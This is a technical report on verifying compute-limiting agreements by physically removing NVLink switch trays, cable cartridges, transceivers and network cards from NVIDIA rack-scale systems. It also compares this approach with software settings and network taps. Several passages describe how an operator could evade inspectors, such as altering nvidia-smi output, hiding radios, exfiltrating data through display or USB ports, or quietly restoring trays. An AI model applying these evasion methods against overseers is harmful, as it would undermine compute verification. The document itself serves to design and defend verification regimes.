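Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* starts with removing all 18 compute trays and all nine switch trays. Under NVIDIA's safety rules, installers fill a rack from the bottom up, with the heaviest equipment lowest, so it makes sense to empty it from the top down. Technicians then unplug the power whip, a cable that feeds the power shelves. Unplugging it may take the strength of two people. They loosen 54 screws in a set order, take off the bracket that supports the cartridges, and pull the cartridges out. According to NVIDIA's user guide, technicians reach the cartridges from the rear. This part of the job needs only a torque screwdriver and two bits.

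Technicians can put the cartridges back. Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack* recommends that two people lift each one onto a clean surface padded with foam or similar material. They remove one dust cover at a time, inspect the connector and replace the cover immediately. They then slide the cartridges along guide rails into the rack in a fixed order. Finally, they tighten the bracket's four corner screws to 26 inch-pounds (about 3 newton-metres), then the other fifty, and return all 27 trays.

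Lenovo tells technicians not to use a cartridge if any of its connectors is damaged, missing or dirty. One bad connector could therefore put a quarter of the rack's NVLink cabling out of use. The removal steps do not mention dust covers, so anyone who wants to reuse the cartridges should have covers ready.

Removing the spine also risks damaging equipment the operator is supposed to keep, because the compute trays have to come out too. Each compute tray has four NVLink connectors, so emptying the rack exposes 72 of them, along with 36 coolant couplings. Removing only the switch trays leaves the compute trays in place.

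### How long the work takes

Lenovo's instructions give times for blowing out the coolant and flushing with nitrogen, but none for the whole job. The estimates below assume that a team of two needs:

- 15 minutes to take a tray out or put one back
- 15 minutes to drain a tray and charge it with nitrogen, or to release the nitrogen and refill it
- one hour for the bracket and all four cartridges, in either direction

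| Job on one rack | Hours for a team of two |
|---|---|
| Remove, drain and charge nine switch trays | 4.5 |
| Remove the switch trays and the spine, then return the compute trays | 14.5 |
| The same, but also draining and refilling the compute trays | 23.5 |

The last row assumes the full procedure for removing a compute tray because Lenovo's instructions refer to it, though a tray that spends only a few hours beside the rack might not need draining. Under the same assumptions, putting everything back takes as long as taking it out. The true figures could easily be half or double these, and timing one experienced team on one rack would settle them.

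NVIDIA's user guide requires a cold restart of the rack after someone replaces a switch tray or a cartridge. Technicians cut the power at the shelves, wait for the power supplies to discharge, and start the switch trays before the compute trays. The prescribed waits total 12 to 14 minutes. Setting up the fabric software and checking the links takes longer, but these steps would add little to the hours of physical work.

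A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 1,390 racks. Fifty teams working around the clock could remove all the switch trays in about five days, or the switch trays and spines in 17 to 27 days. They could reinstall them in the same time if they had the parts. Labour alone would therefore delay a determined operator by days or weeks, and a longer delay requires keeping the parts out of the operator's reach.

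### Who is allowed to do it

In the service manual for the DGX GB200, NVIDIA (2025) lets customers replace only power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and the cache drives in the compute trays. Customers have to contact NVIDIA for anything else. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* similarly lets customers replace drives of the same kind, power supplies and blank panels, but only trained technicians may replace switch trays, cartridges and compute trays. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* adds that Lenovo Service must have certified these technicians.

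These rules are a poor guide to how hard the work is. Lenovo also reserves the M.2 drive, a small storage stick of the kind found in many laptops, for trained technicians. Its equipment lists mention "self-maintainers", customers who service their own racks and have the same hose kits as Lenovo's staff. Large cloud companies may well be among them. NVIDIA's user guide treats replacing a switch tray or cartridge as an ordinary reason to restart a rack.

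So the manufacturers expect someone to change these parts on site, without sending the rack back to a factory, though they don't expect every customer to do it. Negotiators should assume that a large operator has people who can reinstall them, or can train some. The certification rules would not stop a government that had decided to break the agreement.

### Whether the GPUs still work

Removing the switches is a useful alternative to destroying the chips only if the GPUs still work without the switches. NVIDIA's documents suggest that they do, but not conclusively.

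The closest case is a switch tray failure, which NVIDIA (2025) describes in its partition guide for GB200 racks. When a tray fails in a one-rack NVL72, all GPUs lose their NVLink connections. The fabric software marks each GPU as NO_NVLINK and their partition (the group of GPUs that were sharing NVLink) as UNHEALTHY. Administrators can no longer run jobs that use NVLink in that partition, but they can still run jobs on individual GPUs.

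The start-up instructions in the user guide also imply that a compute tray can start without a working NVLink network, but fails to join it. They call for starting the switch trays first, partly to avoid having to restart the compute trays later.

After an ordinary failure, however, eight switch trays remain in the rack, and the fabric software can keep running on one of them. Removing all nine leaves no fabric software running. One of its programs, Fabric Manager, works with the GPU driver to initialise the GPUs. If the driver waits for a reply from Fabric Manager, a GPU in a stripped rack might appear in the list of devices but be unable to run anything.

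Turning NVLink off in the driver might solve this. Debian's copy of *nv-reg.h*, a file from NVIDIA's 2024 open-source driver, describes a setting called NvLinkDisable. After an administrator turns it on and restarts the machine, the driver does not try to start NVLink on any GPU. None of these documents establishes whether a GB200 compute tray needs this setting to run normally when its switches are missing.

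Programs that use several GPUs should need little rewriting. Many exchange data through NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, which detects the available connections and works over PCIe, InfiniBand and Ethernet as well as NVLink. These programs could use the network cards if the optics were still in place.

### What the software reports

The table lists the main programs that run NVLink or report on it.

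| Program | Where it runs | What it does | After all switch trays are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric Manager | Switch tray | Configures and monitors the NVLink network | Absent |
| NVLink Subnet Manager | Switch tray | Discovers the network and sets the switches' routes | Absent |
| NMX-Controller | One switch tray, the "leader" | Runs the other two and takes administrators' commands | Absent |
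| IMEX | Compute trays | Lets trays use one another's GPU memory over NVLink | Present, with nothing to do |
| nvidia-smi | Compute trays | Shows the state of each GPU | Present |

The NO_NVLINK label comes from software on the switch trays, so a rack without those trays would produce no report. An inspector therefore could not use the fabric software to confirm that NVLink was off. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray problems* includes two commands that display the health of a switch tray and the programs running on it, and these would have no tray to run on.

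IMEX communicates between compute trays over the ordinary network. According to NVIDIA's user guide, a single-node machine does not need it, so an operator who treats each compute tray as a separate machine could switch it off. What IMEX would report if left running would also need to be tested.

The remaining software evidence comes from nvidia-smi. NVIDIA says that on a working rack it shows a fabric state of "Completed" and a status of "Success" for each GPU. A GPU in a stripped rack should not show both, but the exact message is undocumented.

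According to the partition guide, the software reads the rack's serial number from a small memory chip on a cable cartridge. After the spine comes out, the software can no longer read the number there, so an inspector who wants to use it has to write it down before the removal starts.

### Leaving some of the trays in

According to the partition guide, losing a single switch tray disables NVLink for every GPU in a one-rack system. An NVL72 with only two of its nine switch trays would therefore probably have no NVLink under the software the guide describes. The earlier calculation for such a rack assumed that the remaining links would still work.

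Losing a compute tray causes much less trouble. Its four GPUs drop out, but the others can keep running. A sample printout in NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* covers seven racks with 123 compute trays instead of the full 126. It lists 54 switch chips with missing links, the number in three racks, yet 491 of the 492 GPUs are healthy. This is what one would expect if three racks were each running with one compute tray missing.

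NVIDIA's *Known Issues* reports that NVLink traffic can fail after an administrator restarts some switch trays but not others, even though the trays are absent only briefly. It advises restarting all the trays together, or restarting the NMX-Controller once they are all back. Running with some trays missing does not appear to be supported.

An agreement that relies on missing hardware should remove all nine switch trays from each rack. Removing only one would save eight-ninths of the labour, but it would be a weak restriction because each GPU would still have 16 of its 18 links physically connected, enough for 1.6 TB/s. Only the software would prevent their use, and NVIDIA could change that with an update. In the version of the machine that spans two racks, the software already has a mode for continuing at reduced speed after links between the racks fail.

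### What to test on a real rack

Someone with access to one NVL72 could answer most of the open questions in a few days. The tester would remove all nine switch trays, restart the compute trays and record:

- whether the driver loads and lists four GPUs per tray
- whether a program runs on one GPU, and then on all four
- what nvidia-smi and IMEX report
- whether turning on NvLinkDisable changes any of these results

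He would then repeat the test with the spine removed, and again with the spine in place and one, two and eight switch trays installed. The tests with different numbers of trays would show whether the links in a partly stripped rack are in fact unusable. The tester should record the software versions, because an update could change the results. Negotiators should have these results before they commit thousands of racks to the procedure, because if the GPUs did not start, it would shut the racks down completely instead of only limiting their connections.

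### Cooling, power and warranty

According to Lenovo Press, a pumping unit in the GB300 rack's cooling system sends coolant through a rear manifold and quick-disconnect couplings to metal plates on the hot components, including the NVSwitch parts. Lenovo's steps for removing a tray do not include closing a valve on the manifold, which suggests that the couplings seal themselves. Removing the switch trays would close nine of the 27 coolant branches. The compute trays would probably get more coolant, but an engineer should check the pressure and adjust the pumps if necessary.

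Removing the switch trays leaves nine open slots in the middle of the rack, which could let warm air from the back return to the front. This matters because fans cool the network cards and drives in the GB200's compute trays, although liquid cools the GPUs and processors. Operators can close the slots with blank panels, which Lenovo lets customers fit themselves. But an inspector in the aisle could not tell whether an ordinary panel had a tray behind it, so the agreement should specify transparent panels or let the inspector take the panels off.

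Power should be the smallest problem. The trays draw power from a shared bus bar, so removing some should not cut off the others. According to NVIDIA, a rack uses about 120 kW and its eight power shelves can supply 33 kW each, so four are enough to run it. The rack needs less power without the switch trays.

The effect on the warranty is unclear. NVIDIA's service manual refers customers to the company's terms and conditions before they modify a system. It also warns that using components other than those specified voids the rack's UL listing, an American safety certification, but it does not mention empty slots. NVIDIA's management software monitors the switch trays, so it might report a stripped rack as permanently faulty. Before removing anything, the operator should get written confirmation from the manufacturer that it will keep supporting the compute trays.

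### Choosing between the trays and the spine

The case for removing the spine as well depends on how much it adds to the restoration time and what it costs.

| | Switch trays only | Switch trays and spine |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per rack | About 4.5 hours | About 14.5 to 23.5 hours |
| Main risk of damage | Spilled coolant, and connectors on trays that the operator is giving up | Also the connectors and couplings of the compute trays that he keeps |
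| To restore the rack | Return nine switch trays | Empty the rack, install four cartridges and return all 27 trays |
| Visible from the front | Nine empty slots | The same slots, with no cable connectors behind them |
| Visible from the rear | Cartridges still in place | No cartridges |

Removing only the switch trays is easier to check, because an inspector can count the nine gaps from the aisle in a few seconds while the rack is running. The spine is harder to see from the front while the compute trays are in place, but once the switch trays are gone, the inspector should be able to shine a torch through the empty slots and look for the spine's connectors.

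Technicians could also take out the spine and slide the switch trays back in. This would cut NVLink just as completely and, by the assumptions above, would also take 14.5 hours without draining. But the operator would keep the switch chips, and the rack would look complete to an inspector from the front.

Leaving the spine in place also leaves its cables running from the GPUs to the empty switch slots. In principle, an operator could build a tray that used these cables to connect some of the GPUs directly to one another, without NVSwitch chips. It is unknown whether the GPUs and NVIDIA's software would work with such links.

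For a restriction that may last only a year or two, removing just the switch trays is the better choice because it is quick, their absence is obvious and the compute trays stay untouched. A longer agreement could require removing the spine too, mainly because the operator would then have to obtain two kinds of part to restore the NVLink connections. The parties could also remove the switch trays from every rack in the first weeks and the spines later, when racks are due for maintenance.

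### Why turning NVLink off in software is weaker

An operator could disable the same links in software, either by turning on the driver's NvLinkDisable setting or by using the fabric software to divide the rack into NVLink partitions. GPUs in different partitions cannot exchange data over NVLink. According to the partition guide, a rack can be divided into anything from one partition of 72 GPUs to 72 partitions of one, so the operator could make each compute tray its own partition of four GPUs.

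Partitions would be better than removal for an honest operator. The four GPUs in each tray would keep their fast links to one another, and the operator would not have to drain coolant or risk damaging connectors.

The operator controls the settings, so an inspector who finds them correct can't know whether they will still be correct hours later. NVIDIA calls a partition a hardware isolation boundary, but software on the switch trays configures it. An administrator can delete a partition with one command and create a larger one with another. NvLinkDisable is a single value that the administrator can change back before the next restart.

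Even readings taken during an inspection may be wrong. NVIDIA's list of known issues describes links that an administrator had turned off through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. After a power cycle, Redfish still listed them as enabled and connected. This error would make an honest operator appear to be cheating, and it shows that the reported state can differ from the real one by accident. NVIDIA recommends using nvidia-smi and similar tools instead, but these run on the operator's own system, so an operator who wanted to deceive an inspector could alter their output.

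Software readings are still an easy way to detect a problem. If nvidia-smi shows "Completed" and "Success" on a rack that should have no switches, something is wrong. The opposite reading is only weak evidence that the switches are gone, because the operator could produce it on an intact rack by changing a setting.

Across a whole site, an operator could also undo a settings change much faster than the removal of the switch trays. The operator could send new settings to all 1,390 racks in the earlier example at once and restart them, perhaps within an hour or two. To refill the empty slots, they would have to bring about 12,500 switch trays into the building and keep 50 teams working around the clock for five days, in view of any cameras the inspectors had installed.

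## Cutting the links between racks

A compute tray can send data out through the ports on its front, whether or not its rack keeps its NVLink. Isolating a rack means closing all of these ports, including the slow ones meant for administrators. Scher and Thiergart propose a cap of 1 megabit per second for an isolated group of GPUs, and an ordinary office network cable can carry a thousand times that.

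### The ways out of a compute tray

The table's GB200 data comes from NVIDIA's *Networking* and *Hardware*, and its GB300 data comes from Lenovo's *Technical specifications* and *Compute tray front view*. Speeds are in gigabits per second (Gb/s).

| Way out | GB200 tray | GB300 tray | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out network cards | 4 ports at 400 Gb/s | 4 ports at 800 Gb/s | GPU traffic between racks |
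| BlueField-3 cards | 4 ports, normally set to 200 Gb/s | 2 ports at up to 400 Gb/s | Storage, users and administration |
| Copper management ports | 4 at 1 Gb/s | 3 at 1 Gb/s | Starting, stopping and monitoring the tray |
| USB 3.0 port | Check on site | 1, nominally 5 Gb/s | Installing software |
| Micro-USB console port | Check on site | 1, probably about 0.0001 Gb/s | Finding faults |
| Display port | Check on site | 1, output only | Connecting a monitor |
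| Removable drives | 4 of 3.84 TB | Up to 8 of 4 TB | Storing data in the tray |

The assumed console speed is 115,200 bits per second, NVIDIA's default for the serial port on a switch tray. A diagram from Supermicro, another manufacturer, shows a similar tray with the same USB, micro-USB and display ports.

A GB200 rack has 144 optical sockets and a GB300 rack has 108. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, all network ports on the GB200 are at the front of the rack, so an inspector can count them from one aisle. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* lists the GB300's BlueField ports at 200 Gb/s, while Lenovo lists them at 400 Gb/s. The lower speed is a setting, so negotiators should assume 400 Gb/s.

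The display port only sends data out, but a recording device could capture the video. At 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, 60 frames per second and an assumed 24 bits per pixel, the video carries about 3.3 Gb/s. The display port and a USB port for incoming data would together make a workable two-way link. A technician could also carry data out by hand, since the GB300's drives can be removed while the tray is running. One 4 TB drive holds four full copies of Llama 3.1 405B.

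The management ports are harder to close because the operator needs some of them to run the rack. One port on each tray leads to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can turn the tray on and off. NVIDIA requires this controller to support serial-over-LAN, which sends the tray's text console over the network, so data from the main processors can also leave through this port.

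NVIDIA's parts table for the GB300 lists 71 copper management cables per rack. That total matches two for each compute tray, three for each of the nine switch trays and one for each of the eight power shelves. If NVIDIA counted them this way, the third port on each compute tray, which serves the operating system, has no cable. The corresponding port on the GB200 is listed as "Not Connected". After technicians remove the switch trays, an inspector should find 44 cables. If an operator also connected the spare port on each of the 18 compute trays, the rack could send out the 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B in about six minutes.

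These copper cables lead to two management switches in the rack, which have their own optical connections to the outside. NVIDIA's table lists four 100 Gb/s transceivers per rack for these switches, in addition to the 108 in the compute trays. If an agreement did not cover these four, the rack would still have a fast connection to the outside.

### Where to cut

The operator can pull out the transceivers, remove the network cards, take away the switches outside the rack, or disconnect the fibres. No manufacturer appears to publish times for these jobs on an NVL72, so the estimates below assume:

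- two minutes for one person to disconnect a transceiver's fibres, cap them, pull the module out and record its serial number
- 30 minutes for two people to open a compute tray and remove its network cards, plus the earlier estimates for moving and draining trays
- one hour for two people to disconnect and remove an outside switch
- 30 seconds for one person to unplug or cut a fibre and cap it

| Method | Parts per GB300 rack | Person-hours per rack | What an inspector can see |
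|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the transceivers | 108 | 3.6 | Empty sockets on the front, even while the rack runs |
| Remove the network cards | 54 | 36 to 54 | Openings where the sockets were, though he has to open a tray to check inside |
| Remove the outside switches | About 7 | 14 | Gaps in other racks, while the compute rack looks unchanged |
| Disconnect the fibres | 180 | 1.5 | Loose or cut ends, with the transceivers still in place |

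By the same measure, removing nine switch trays takes nine person-hours.

**Transceivers.** Pulling them out is quick and low-risk, because technicians do not have to open a tray or drain coolant. However, the empty sockets accept new transceivers, which many companies make, as well as copper cables with suitable connectors at both ends. Cisco lists a 3-metre copper cable for 200 Gb/s ports. An operator could use such cables to join neighbouring racks without transceivers, so each empty socket needs a plug that the operator can't remove unnoticed.

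**Network cards.** Removing the cards also removes the sockets. In a GB300 tray, the four scale-out cards are on two boards, so technicians would remove two boards and one BlueField-3 card from each tray, or 54 parts per rack. The closest published instructions are for other machines. Lenovo's instructions for the GB200 NVL4, a smaller relative of the NVL72, are to take out the tray, remove its cover and a cross bar, and disconnect the cables from the main board. Lenovo's *Remove the OSFP module*, which covers the part that holds the optical sockets, also calls for thermal grease and new pads. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 I/O Bay Replacement*, written for the DGX B300, starts with shutting down the machine and sliding out the motherboard tray.

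Putting the cards back would take as long as removing them, so this method is slower to undo than pulling transceivers. But it leaves empty slots, and Lenovo Press notes that operators can add fast networking through the tray's PCIe slots. Someone should test whether a tray starts normally without its cards. If technicians have already taken out the compute trays to remove the spine, removing the cards too would add only about 18 person-hours per rack.

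Removing the switches outside the racks affects every rack that shares them, including any that the agreement does not cover. Without them, an operator could still connect the racks by running fibres directly from one rack's network cards to the next rack's. That would be enough to average gradients in a ring, a common method in which each machine sends data only to the next.

Disconnecting the fibres is the weakest method. They unplug at both ends, so the operator can replace a cut fibre with a new cable in less than a minute.

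Pulling the transceivers and blocking the sockets is the best default. Removing the cards is worth the extra work under a long agreement, particularly if the spine is being removed anyway.

### Counting the parts for eight racks

NVIDIA's table gives these quantities for a GB300 installation with 576 GPUs:

| Part | One rack | Eight racks |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-out network cards | 72 | 576 |
| BlueField-3 cards | 18 | 144 |
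| Transceivers in the compute trays | 108 | 864 |
| Transceivers at the other end of those links | 90 | 720 |
| Fibres from the compute trays | 180 | 1,440 |
| Scale-out switches | 12 | 44 |
| Switches for storage and users | 2 | 11 |
| Management switches | 2 | 16 |
| Transceivers on the management switches | 4 | 32 |
| Copper management cables | 71 | 568 |

At two minutes each, the 864 transceivers in the compute trays would take 28.8 hours, or about one working day for four people.

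Cisco's design for eight racks also has 44 scale-out switches, but its cheaper version has only 22 because it gives each network card one connection instead of two. Both versions have 576 modules that plug into the scale-out cards. An inspector should therefore count modules at the compute trays, where the total depends on the rack model and not on how the operator built the network.

Removing the 864 transceivers would leave many others in the building. The switches hold 720 at the far ends of the tray links and another 1,664 on links between switches. Cisco uses modules with a different heat sink at the switch end, so the switch modules may not fit the scale-out cards. The support servers, the ordinary machines that manage the cluster, pose a more direct risk because they use 48 single-port transceivers of the kind that fits the BlueField-3 cards. Shared among eight racks, these would give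 each rack six transceivers and 300 GB/s, more than twice the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for ordinary data-parallel training. An agreement should also cover these modules, or require the removal of the switches they would connect to.

### The connection that has to stay

An isolated rack that serves users still has to receive requests, return answers and occasionally load a new model. A slow link can carry the requests and answers, but would take weeks or months to transfer a large model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that transferring Llama 3.1 405B at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. At the same speed, DeepSeek-R1 in 4-bit form, which is 336 GB, would take a month.

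The simplest arrangement is a single copper port with a device that limits its speed. Standard Ethernet runs at 1 Gb/s or more, so the limiter would need special hardware or settings that the operator can't change. If the rack keeps its NVLink, one limited port can serve all 72 GPUs. If the NVLink switch trays have been removed, every compute tray needs its own limiter, because with only one at the rack's exit, the trays could still exchange data at 1 Gb/s through the management switches.

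The operator would also have to change how the rack sends text. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) estimates that each token takes about 250 bytes in the format AI companies commonly use to stream answers over the internet. A bare token number takes about two bytes. The rack should therefore send only the token numbers, and a server outside the rack should add the rest.

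Scher and Thiergart suggest setting separate limits for each direction. In their example of 128 H100s, incoming questions need up to 85 KB/s, while outgoing answers need only about 17 KB/s. Data-parallel training has to send as much as it receives, so a tighter outgoing limit would hinder it with little effect on users. Images and video are harder to accommodate. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many racks to text and supervising more closely a few that handle other media, or letting models accept images but answer only in text.

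Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch with two positions. In the fast position, the link would run at 400 gigabits per second, and Llama 3.1 405B would load in about 16 seconds.

A cheating operator could also use the fast position to exchange gradients, so the interval between openings matters. Scher and Thiergart suggest 48 hours. At the 6.2 seconds per step of Meta's training run, a rack would take about 27,900 steps in that time. The longest interval they quote from tests of DiLoCo is 500 steps. If the switch opened every hour, the racks could exchange data about every 580 steps, which is close to the interval that has worked on a small model. Allowing data only into the rack during these openings would remove most of this risk.

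The switch would probably be new hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take less than two years to develop and say that plugging and unplugging cables would work in the meantime.

**Loading models under supervision.** An operator could copy a model onto a drive outside the rack, then insert the drive while an inspector watches. This needs no new equipment. A rack with NVLink could load the model from one drive, but without NVLink, each compute tray running the model would need its own drive. To stop the drives from carrying gradients between racks, the agreement could require that they stay in the rack until an inspector sees them destroyed, and that the drive bays stay locked between inspections.

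Supervised loading combined with a limited port seems the most practical choice for the first year or two. An operator who changes models often would find it slow, and might pay for the two-position switch once someone had built and tested it.

### Hidden links and Faraday cages

A cap of 1 megabit per second is low enough that a small hidden device could get around it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone. That is 62.5 MB/s, almost five times what they estimate low-communication training would need. They also cite the SWARM experiment, which trained billion-parameter models efficiently over connections of that speed. Those models were small, but the result shows why a limit of hundreds of megabits per second would not be safe.

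An operator could hide a radio inside a compute tray or plug one into the USB port. Scher and Thiergart suggest a metal enclosure, called a Faraday cage, as a defence. An NVL72 that keeps its NVLink would need one cage around the whole rack.

A cage limits where cables can enter a rack, but the rack still needs openings for power, coolant and air, and a cable passing through one of them could carry data. An inspector could compare everything that passes through the metal with a short agreed list, which is easier than searching behind a row of racks for one extra fibre. Builders would have to fit filters or narrow metal channels at the openings to stop radio signals leaking through. Scher and Thiergart expect that these security problems can be solved, but they give no design or price.

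Signals that computers emit by accident are a much smaller concern. The literature survey by nacicankaya found that one of the fastest demonstrated methods, which picks up radio emissions from memory chips, carries about 1,000 bits per second, a thousandth of the proposed cap, over three metres. The survey suggests radio jamming as a cheap defence in buildings where nobody needs wireless equipment. Jamming might also help against hidden radios.

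### Monitoring the links instead

The parties could also leave the links in place and install network taps, which copy data as it passes. In the system nacicankaya describes, the operator declares what work the machines are doing. The taps record the time of each message and a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, while the operator keeps the message itself. An inspector can later ask for particular messages, and a secure computing facility checks that they match the hashes and the declared work. The operator can put a second tap on the output of the first taps to make sure they do not leak secrets.

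The estimated cost depends on where the taps go:

| Traffic | Cost as a share of the data centre | What the taps would record |
|---|---|---|
| In and out of the building | About 0.01 percent or less | All of it |
| To and from storage | 0.3 to 0.5 percent | Hashes of all of it |
| Between GPUs over fibre | 0.2 to 1.5 percent | Random samples |
| Between GPUs over copper NVLink | No estimate | Possibly samples, with the help of chip makers |

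The first estimate is robust because it already assumes 100 times the traffic that serving text would produce. The equipment would still cost only $885,000 for a data centre worth about $9.3 billion. The lowest estimate for traffic between GPUs assumes taps on every link between large groups of GPUs and an optical switch that selects one link at a time, so that about 0.01 percent of the data is recorded. These figures cover only materials, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running cables around the taps.

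Tapping fibre is fairly simple because a glass splitter can divert 5 or 10 percent of the light without electronics. This works best on single-mode fibre, whose narrow core lets light take only one path. Multimode fibre has a wider core and usually has too little light to spare. NVIDIA's GB300 table specifies multimode fibre between the compute trays and the switches, while Cisco's version of the same design uses single-mode. Two sites built to NVIDIA's design could therefore differ in how easily inspectors could tap them. Replacing multimode equipment would cost about 1 percent of the data centre's value.

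Copying traffic from copper links is much harder, because NVLink signals fade so much along the cable that the receiver needs heavy processing to recover them. A simple splitter would not work. One solution is to change the NVSwitch chip so that it copies some of the traffic to a separate port, which only NVIDIA could do. Another is to insert a retimer, a chip that receives the signal and sends it on again. Each current retimer adds a delay of about 60 nanoseconds, and retimer makers would have to add an output for the copied data. Even at best, nacicankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

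Taps on the fibres would therefore miss any training that stayed within one rack, even a run above the MIRI draft's limit. Taps on storage and on traffic leaving the building might detect this training when the operator loaded the data or copied out the finished model. Removing the switch trays would slow the training.

Taps also could not be installed everywhere soon. Sampling GPU traffic worldwide would require an estimated 390,600 optical switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. The assessment suggests starting with taps at the edges of buildings and adding the rest over the following months and years. No one appears to have demonstrated a complete system yet, and the amount of data an operator could hide in permitted traffic is still a rough guess.

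Taps are better than removal for an honest operator because the cluster keeps its full capability. The difference matters most if an operator leaves the agreement. With taps, the operator can expel the inspectors and start a large training run the same day, but if the transceivers are gone and the sockets are blocked, the operator first has to find and install replacements.

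## Machines in which the links cannot simply be pulled out

Technicians can take the switches out of an NVL72 because NVIDIA put them in separate drawers. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that most GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, are in racks of this design. The other Blackwell GPUs and NVIDIA's earlier AI chips are mostly in smaller servers, and newer racks differ in ways that affect removal. On some of these machines, it is better to leave the switches in place and cut only the links to other machines.

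### Eight-GPU servers

HGX is NVIDIA's eight-GPU board, which other manufacturers build into their own servers. NVIDIA sells its own version as DGX servers, such as the DGX B200. In both, the NVSwitch chips sit on the same board as the GPUs. A technician can replace a GPU because each one is a module in a socket, but the switch chips are not on a tray that slides out.

The closest published procedure, Lenovo's *Remove the B200 NVSwitch and retimer cold plate module*, covers only the liquid-cooled plate on top of the switch chips. It requires a trained technician, a second person and a lift that can carry 181 kg. They take out the fans, the processor and power assemblies, and the cold plates of all eight GPUs. They then loosen 18 screws one turn at a time in a set order, lift out the plate and clean the chips underneath. The switch chips stay on the board. Manufacturers normally solder such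 chips in place, so removing them would require a workshop, and a mistake could ruin the board.

The parties could instead:

- cut the server's links to other machines and leave its NVLink intact
- turn NVLink off in the driver, which the operator can reverse with a restart
- take out some of the GPU modules, if the server still starts without them
- destroy the switch chips where they are, which is permanent and might stop the GPUs from starting

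Cutting the outside links is the best of these options because eight GPUs are already a small group. Under the same assumptions as for the NVL72, an isolated server with eight B200s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, compared with 160 days for an isolated rack. But the server would still reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model in about five months. It would also have the computing power of about 20 H100s, which is still above the draft's threshold of 16 for supervision.

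The parts that connect a server to the outside are fairly easy to reach. NVIDIA's service manual for the DGX B200 (2025) allows customers to replace the storage network card and an ordinary Ethernet card themselves. The manual also has chapters on replacing the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards, but none on the GPU board or the NVSwitch chips. As with the NVL72, pulling the transceivers and blocking the sockets would be quicker than removing the cards.

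### The GB200 NVL4

The GB200 NVL4 has four GPUs in one water-cooled tray. The tray holds two main boards side by side, and a smaller circuit board called the NVLink interposer connects them. Technicians can remove this interposer, so the NVL4's links are easier to remove than the HGX board's, but harder than those of the NVL72, whose switch trays slide out.

Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board* states that the interposer has to come off before either main board. Technicians turn off the tray, disconnect the external cables and take the tray out of its enclosure. They then remove the cover, a cross bar and the rear wall. Lenovo's *Remove the NVLink interposer board* specifies a special fixture for removing the interposer, with a handle that moves a bracket forward when rotated forward. Reinstalling the board requires a separate jig. Technicians have to keep the water loop on a carrier throughout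 the work to avoid damaging it.

The two GPUs and the processor on each main board should still be able to exchange data. Someone should test whether the two GPUs keep any NVLink connection between them, and whether the tray starts normally without the interposer.

Removing the interposer is less useful than removing a switch tray. The NVL4's NVLink network connects only four GPUs, the same number as in one compute tray of an NVL72, so cutting the tray's outside links already leaves a very small group. The interposer is also inside the tray, so an inspector cannot see whether it is missing unless someone opens the cover. Removing it makes sense only if the parties want to slow down model serving as well as training.

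### Vera Rubin NVL72

The Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, combines 72 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs with Vera processors and was in commercial use by late 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that production was ramping up. The first commercial racks shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The article estimates that $20 billion in sales would amount to between 2,550 and 3,975 racks if NVIDIA sold only complete racks. NVIDIA took in nearly $20 billion from the platform in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) adds that large cloud companies had the systems running in about a month. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) names Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and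 Oracle Cloud among them.

**Switch trays.** The rack still has nine switch trays, but each holds four switch chips instead of two. Chu and colleagues explain that the copper spine has as many cables as the GB300's. NVIDIA doubled the speed to 3.6 TB/s per GPU by sending signals in both directions over the same wires at once. Removing the trays should therefore take about as much work as on the older racks.

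NVIDIA claims that technicians can swap one of the new switch trays while the rack is running, that traffic reroutes around a missing switch, and that a partly filled rack keeps working. By contrast, losing one switch tray on a one-rack GB200 system disables NVLink for every GPU.

This makes removal more convenient, because the operator could take out the first tray without stopping all work. It also makes cheating easier. An operator would probably have to return all nine trays to restore NVLink on a GB200 rack, but one tray might be enough to restore some of it on a Vera Rubin rack. A single tray carries a ninth of each GPU's NVLink bandwidth, or 400 GB/s, which is the full NVLink speed of the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. NVIDIA does not give the minimum number of trays, so someone should test this. Until then, an agreement should require the removal of all nine and treat the return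 of even one as a serious violation.

NVIDIA rebuilt the compute trays from modules that plug into a circuit board in the middle of the tray, with no internal cables or fans. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said this cut assembly from two hours to five minutes. A compute tray still has to go offline for maintenance. Because the tray has no fans, warm air returning through empty switch slots should matter less than on a GB200.

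The network cards are now in four modules at the front of each tray. ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte NVIDIA Vera Rubin and More at NVIDIA GTC 2026* shows a connector that lets technicians service them from the front of the rack. Each tray also has one BlueField-4 module, so a rack has 90 modules to remove. If each took one person ten minutes, the job would take 15 person-hours, compared with 36 to 54 for the network cards in a GB300 rack.

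However, each of the four front modules also holds a slot for the tray's local storage, so removing a module would also remove its drive, which an isolated tray could use to load models. Pulling the transceivers and blocking the sockets is still the better choice.

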